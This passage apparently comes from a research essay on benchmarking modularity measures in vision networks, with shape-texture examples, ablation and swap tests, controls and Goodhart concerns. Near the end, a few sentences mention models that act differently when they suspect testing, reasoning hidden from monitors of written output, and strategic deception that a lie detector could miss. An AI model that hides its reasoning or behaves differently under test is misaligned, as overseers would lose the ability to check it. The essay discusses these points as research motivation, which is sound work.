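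| Scores from interventions on weights, units and directions | Missing modules at one level, or counting information the network doesn't use | Some networks of Saha and colleagues scored 0.00 for units and 0.47 for directions |
| Positive and negative controls | Trusting a measure that misses known parts or invents them | A retrained readout could identify digits even when a module's recurrent weights were random |
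| Several random starts and architectures | Generalizing from an unusual network | On MNIST, pruned fully connected networks often passed the shuffle test and convolutional ones failed |
| A finetuned control for altered networks | Crediting pruning with a change that retraining caused | Zhang found that finetuning alone made important units less specific to a class |
| Natural photographs held back until the method is fixed | Tuning a method to artificial images | Coincidental matches on bird photographs disappeared when researchers changed one attribute |

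### An illustration with ten shapes and ten textures

The following benchmark is a hypothetical example, and all its accuracies are invented. A program draws one object per image, with one of ten shapes, such as a cone or a mug, and one of ten textures, such as brick or fur. The shapes are numbered 0 to 9, and so are the textures. Position, size, lighting and background vary at random.

| Version | Pairing | Required answer | What a modularity measure should find |
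|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each shape always has the texture with the same number | That number | No double dissociation between shape and texture |
| B | All 100 combinations are equally common | The shape and the texture, as two answers | A double dissociation if the network separates them |
| C | All 100 combinations are equally common | Shape plus texture, modulo 10 | Separate parts only if an intervention reveals them |

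In version A, either shape or texture is enough to give the answer. Researchers can find out which one the network uses by showing it new combinations, such as shape 3 with texture 7. If it answers 7, it is relying on texture. Its activations may still contain information about shape, so researchers who measure only that information could wrongly conclude that the network has a shape module. A double dissociation is impossible on the original images because shape and texture have the same number, so damage that impairs one answer also impairs the other.

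Researchers can also adjust the pairing between the extremes while asking for both answers, as in version B. With probability r, an object gets the texture that matches its shape, and otherwise it gets any of the ten at random. Someone who can see only the shape can then guess the texture with this accuracy:

r + (1 − r) ÷ 10

Textures can be identified from shapes alone with 10% accuracy when r is 0 and 55% when r is 0.5. A network that loses its texture reader could still reach 55% at the second setting, so 55% is the right chance level there. Béna and Goodman similarly varied the link between their two digits by changing how often the digits were equal.

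### Why a correct sum doesn't prove separate parts

Version C combines two factors, much like adding two digits. A network that ignores either factor will be right only 10% of the time, so 95% accuracy shows that it uses both.

But the network might not process shape and texture separately. A layer could have 100 units, each of which responds to one combination of shape and texture and raises the output for the correct sum. The unit for shape 3 with texture 4 would raise the output for 7. This network would always be right, and it would go straight from the combination to the sum. Accuracy can't distinguish it from a network that has one part for shape, one for texture and a final step that adds them.

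Ablation alone isn't enough either, since losing either factor lowers accuracy on the sum to chance. A better test exchanges activity between two images:

| Activity used | Expected answer if the parts are separate |
|---|---|
| All from image 1 (shape 3, texture 4) | 7 |
| Shape part from image 2 (shape 8, texture 1), the rest from image 1 | 2 |
| Texture part from image 2, the rest from image 1 | 4 |
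| Both parts from image 2 | 9 |

The network with 100 combination units can't pass because it would need the unit for shape 8 with texture 4 to output 2 in the second row. That unit is inactive for both images, so exchanging activity between them can't activate it.

Researchers have to run this test on layers before the last hidden layer. The ten output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activity, and adding separate evidence from shape and texture can't identify the sum of their values modulo 10. A network that gets the sums right must therefore have already combined shape and texture by the last hidden layer.

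Researchers could also withhold some combinations during training to test whether the network can handle new ones, but this can create a shortcut. Suppose that, for each shape, they withhold the textures with the same number and the next number, with 0 following 9. Knowing only the shape then rules out two of the ten sums, which raises chance accuracy from 10% to 12.5%, even though the dataset looks balanced because every shape, texture and sum loses two of its ten combinations. In their 2021 experiment, Béna and Goodman left out the equivalent pairs of digits to avoid ambiguous answers and balance odd and even cases, so each digit gave a little information about the other.

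### Calculating a dissociation

Suppose a method yields two candidate parts of a network trained on version B. Researchers then remove each part in turn and test the network on new images.

| Network | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | Selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 95% | – |
| Part 1 removed | 30% | 90% | 65 − 5 = 60 points |
| Part 2 removed | 92% | 25% | 70 − 3 = 67 points |

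This is a strong double dissociation. It scores 65 − 5 = 60 points, or 0.60, on the measure that Saha and colleagues use.

Both removals are necessary. If the researchers had removed only part 2, texture recognition might have dropped more just because texture was harder to recognise. Removing part 1 rules this out, because it mainly impairs shape recognition.

A benchmark should also compare the accuracy lost by removing a part with the accuracy lost by removing random parts of the same size, because some networks are more fragile than others. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the nodes with their average activity, the original vision transformer kept 76% of its accuracy. Versions with 70% of their weights pruned kept about half, and versions with 90% pruned kept almost none. A large drop in a pruned network may therefore reveal little about the part that was removed.

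A test for separate shape and texture directions can be too easy to pass in the last hidden layer. The ten shape scores and ten texture scores are all weighted sums of that layer's activity. If the layer has more than 20 units, an invertible map can usually put the shape sums in one block and the texture sums in another. Setting one block to zero then erases one answer without changing the other. This would work even if the layer had random weights and only the output weights were trained. Researchers should therefore test earlier layers, where the altered activity passes through more of the network, and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

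Weight masks have a similar problem at the output, where the two answers have separate weights by design. Researchers should keep those weights in place when they test whether the rest of the network is modular.

### Networks with known answers

The positive control for version B is a pair of unconnected networks, one trained on shapes and the other on textures. Every measure should detect the two networks as separate parts. The graph of weights has to exclude the input pixels, because both networks take the same image as input and the shared pixels would connect them.

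A second positive control hides the parts from measures that look at units. Take a layer's activations, h, after the function that turns negative values to zero. Rotate them with a matrix R, then undo the rotation before applying the next weights, W:

W × R⁻¹ × R × h = W × h

The network's answers don't change, but each coordinate of the activations between the two rotations is now a mixture of units from both networks. With a random rotation, removing half of the coordinates removes, on average, half of the shape activity and half of the texture activity. Measures of single units should therefore fail on this copy, while measures of directions should score about as well as before.

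The rotated copy is also a good test of the search for directions. It is known to contain a separation, so a failed search must be due to the method, whereas on an ordinary network there may have been nothing to find. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their search is sensitive to settings such as how many dimensions each function may use. In one set of their networks, a rotation scored 0.73 and an invertible map 0.70. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the more flexible search didn't find the best available separation.

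Negative controls test for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The 2025 paper gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations still predicted, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

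The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a randomized network. The paper therefore recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random weights. It also suggests randomizing one block at a time or using a partly trained network, which could help show where and when an effect appears. For version C, the layer of 100 combination units is another negative control, because it has no separate shape and texture parts to exchange.

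### Repeating the test and altering the network

Each version should be tested on networks of several widths, from too small to solve the task to much larger than necessary. Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 units in their main comparison because these could learn the task without much spare capacity. Accuracy stayed above chance and below its ceiling. If a separation appears at only one width, researchers should report that width with the result.

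Harder benchmarks also need enough networks trained from different random starts. Suppose all ten networks tested show a double dissociation. If 26% of all such networks lacked one, this result would still occur about 5% of the time. Ten networks can therefore support the claim that separation is common, but not that it is nearly universal.

A harder benchmark needs to cover several architectures and training recipes, because more random starts of the same model can't replace them. Zhang tested two vision transformers of similar design, DeiT-III and DeiT-B. Compared with a finetuned control, pruning made the units that mattered most to a class slightly better at distinguishing that class in DeiT-III but worse in DeiT-B. A study of only one model would have suggested that pruning generally has the effect seen in that model.

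The same study shows why altered networks need a finetuned control. Zhang made 14 comparisons of units, autoencoder features and attribution maps after pruning 70% of the weights. In 10, finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning. In the illustration, researchers who prune a network to make it more modular should give an unpruned copy the same additional training, then calculate both dissociation scores.

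Small choices in the method can matter as much as changes to the network. In one of Zhang's tests, circuits in a heavily pruned model were 1.46 percentage points larger than in the original when the search processed images in random order, and 6.1 points larger when it processed all the images of the target class first. The benchmark should therefore fix such settings in advance or report results for several.

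### Artificial control and realistic images

Rendered objects, unlike photographs, let researchers change one property and keep everything else the same. A program can draw the same mug in brick and then in fur, so if a network's answer changes, researchers know that the texture caused it. But a network that has learned ten shapes and ten textures may be organised differently from one that has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

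Photographs are more realistic, but nobody knows which parts a network trained on them should have. A network trained on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet might have separate parts for the two datasets, for living things and objects, or for eyes and wheels. Any of these divisions could be useful, so treating one as the right answer would be arbitrary. The benchmark could instead score how well researchers predict, before removing a proposed part, which photographs the network will then misclassify. Removing random parts of the same size would provide the baseline.

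Photographs can also have conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Saha and colleagues tested their content and style directions on such images. The content directions followed shape and the style directions followed texture, even though the method had learned them from photographs rendered in the style of paintings. This is a useful test on new images, but again it doesn't use ablation.

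A benchmark can use a complex system and still have known answers. In one experiment, researchers applied standard methods from neuroscience, including ablation, to a microprocessor whose design was fully known. The methods produced plausible accounts that failed to explain how the chip worked. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent would be to hide known parts in a large, realistic model. But training the model to contain those parts may also make them unusually easy to find.

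The best compromise is to use rendered objects first and photographs last. Researchers would choose a method and its settings on the rendered objects, then run it once on held-out photographs. They would have reason to reject a method that failed on the joined networks. If it failed only on the photographs, the failure would be harder to explain, so they would need intermediate tests, such as adding photographic backgrounds or more shapes, to find where the method stopped working.

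### Can researchers simply maximize the score?

One objection is that interpretability can't have a benchmark like ImageNet. A classifier's accuracy measures much of what its designers want, so they can try many ideas with little theory and keep whatever scores best. A modularity score is only a proxy for how well people understand a network. If researchers choose methods by the score alone, they may end up with methods that raise it without making networks easier to understand.

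If every network contains one part for shape and one of equal size for texture, a method can score well by always dividing networks into two equal parts, without learning to recognise a network with five parts or none. Negative controls would expose this trick, and varying the number and size of the parts would make similar tricks harder. But no list of controls can rule out every trick, and the audit of autoencoder benchmarks found that trained autoencoders can outscore one built from the correct answers.

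The objection is a good reason not to rank methods by a single number, but researchers can still use the benchmark to reject methods that fail known cases. They can report separate results for missed parts, false alarms and photographs. For methods that pass, they still need ordinary scientific precautions, including predictions made in advance and tests by people who didn't develop the method.

### Judging methods by their use

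Another view is that researchers should judge methods by how well they work on practical problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues for choosing a problem that matters and measuring progress with a *proxy task*, a concrete test that stands in for the larger goal. Its main example of what goes wrong without a proxy task is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders.

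The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, it was unclear what a better but still imperfect reconstruction meant. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

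*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. As of December 2026, the team has moved from its long-term effort to explain models completely to work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that isn't visible in models' written reasoning and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says that monitoring what models write may become less effective as more of their reasoning happens internally.

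These are strong reasons to test whether a method is useful, especially when people need to deal with problems in current models. But usefulness doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. Google DeepMind describes a case in which researchers made a language model less likely to act on the suspicion that it was being tested by changing its activations along one direction. They did this with a highly incomplete understanding of how the model worked, so their success provides little evidence about whether it has separate modules.

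As with other scores, a method can also do well on a practical task without achieving the real goal. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly state an intention to lie, then miss more strategic deception. The team proposes to keep checking whether the task still represents the real goal.

The two approaches can be combined, because a practical task can require understanding. In the illustration, researchers could train a network to name shapes while 91% of the objects have the matching texture (r = 0.9). A network that uses only texture would be right 91% of the time in training but 10% of the time when textures are random. The task would be to stop the network relying on texture without retraining it. A method that has found separate parts for shape and texture should help, and should beat simpler repairs, such as subtracting a single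 direction associated with texture. This task would test whether the modules are useful, and the joined networks would test whether the method can find them correctly.

An image benchmark can't show that methods that work on it will also detect misaligned behaviour in a language model. Researchers need to test the methods on language models to show that.

### Why MNIST is still useful as a first filter

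The strongest argument for MNIST is that researchers can use it to rule out bad methods with little compute. Suppose they want to compare ten measures, and testing one on harder images takes 100 times as much compute as testing it on MNIST. If one MNIST test takes one unit of compute, testing all ten measures on the harder images takes 1,000 units. If the researchers test all ten on MNIST first and eliminate seven, the total is 10 + 300 = 310 units, and they can use the rest for more random starts and controls.

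Experiments on MNIST have already exposed serious problems, including the retrained readout that succeeded even with random weights. Because the dataset is so small, Béna and Goodman could also check that weight masks performed substantially better in trained networks than in random ones, and repeat their measurements ten times across the full range of connections between modules.

The filter should use pairs of images instead of single digits, ideally a digit with an item of clothing, so that the two parts require different computations. Such small tasks can also be varied. When Shi and colleagues replaced arithmetic with logical rules, they still found weights that favoured one calculation, but the calculations overlapped to a different extent, which a single task would not have revealed.

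The main risk is rejecting a good method because of a quirk of MNIST, such as its black backgrounds. Researchers should therefore reject a measure of modularity only if it fails on controls with known answers. If it can't distinguish two unconnected digit classifiers at the level it claims to measure, there is little reason to test it on photographs.
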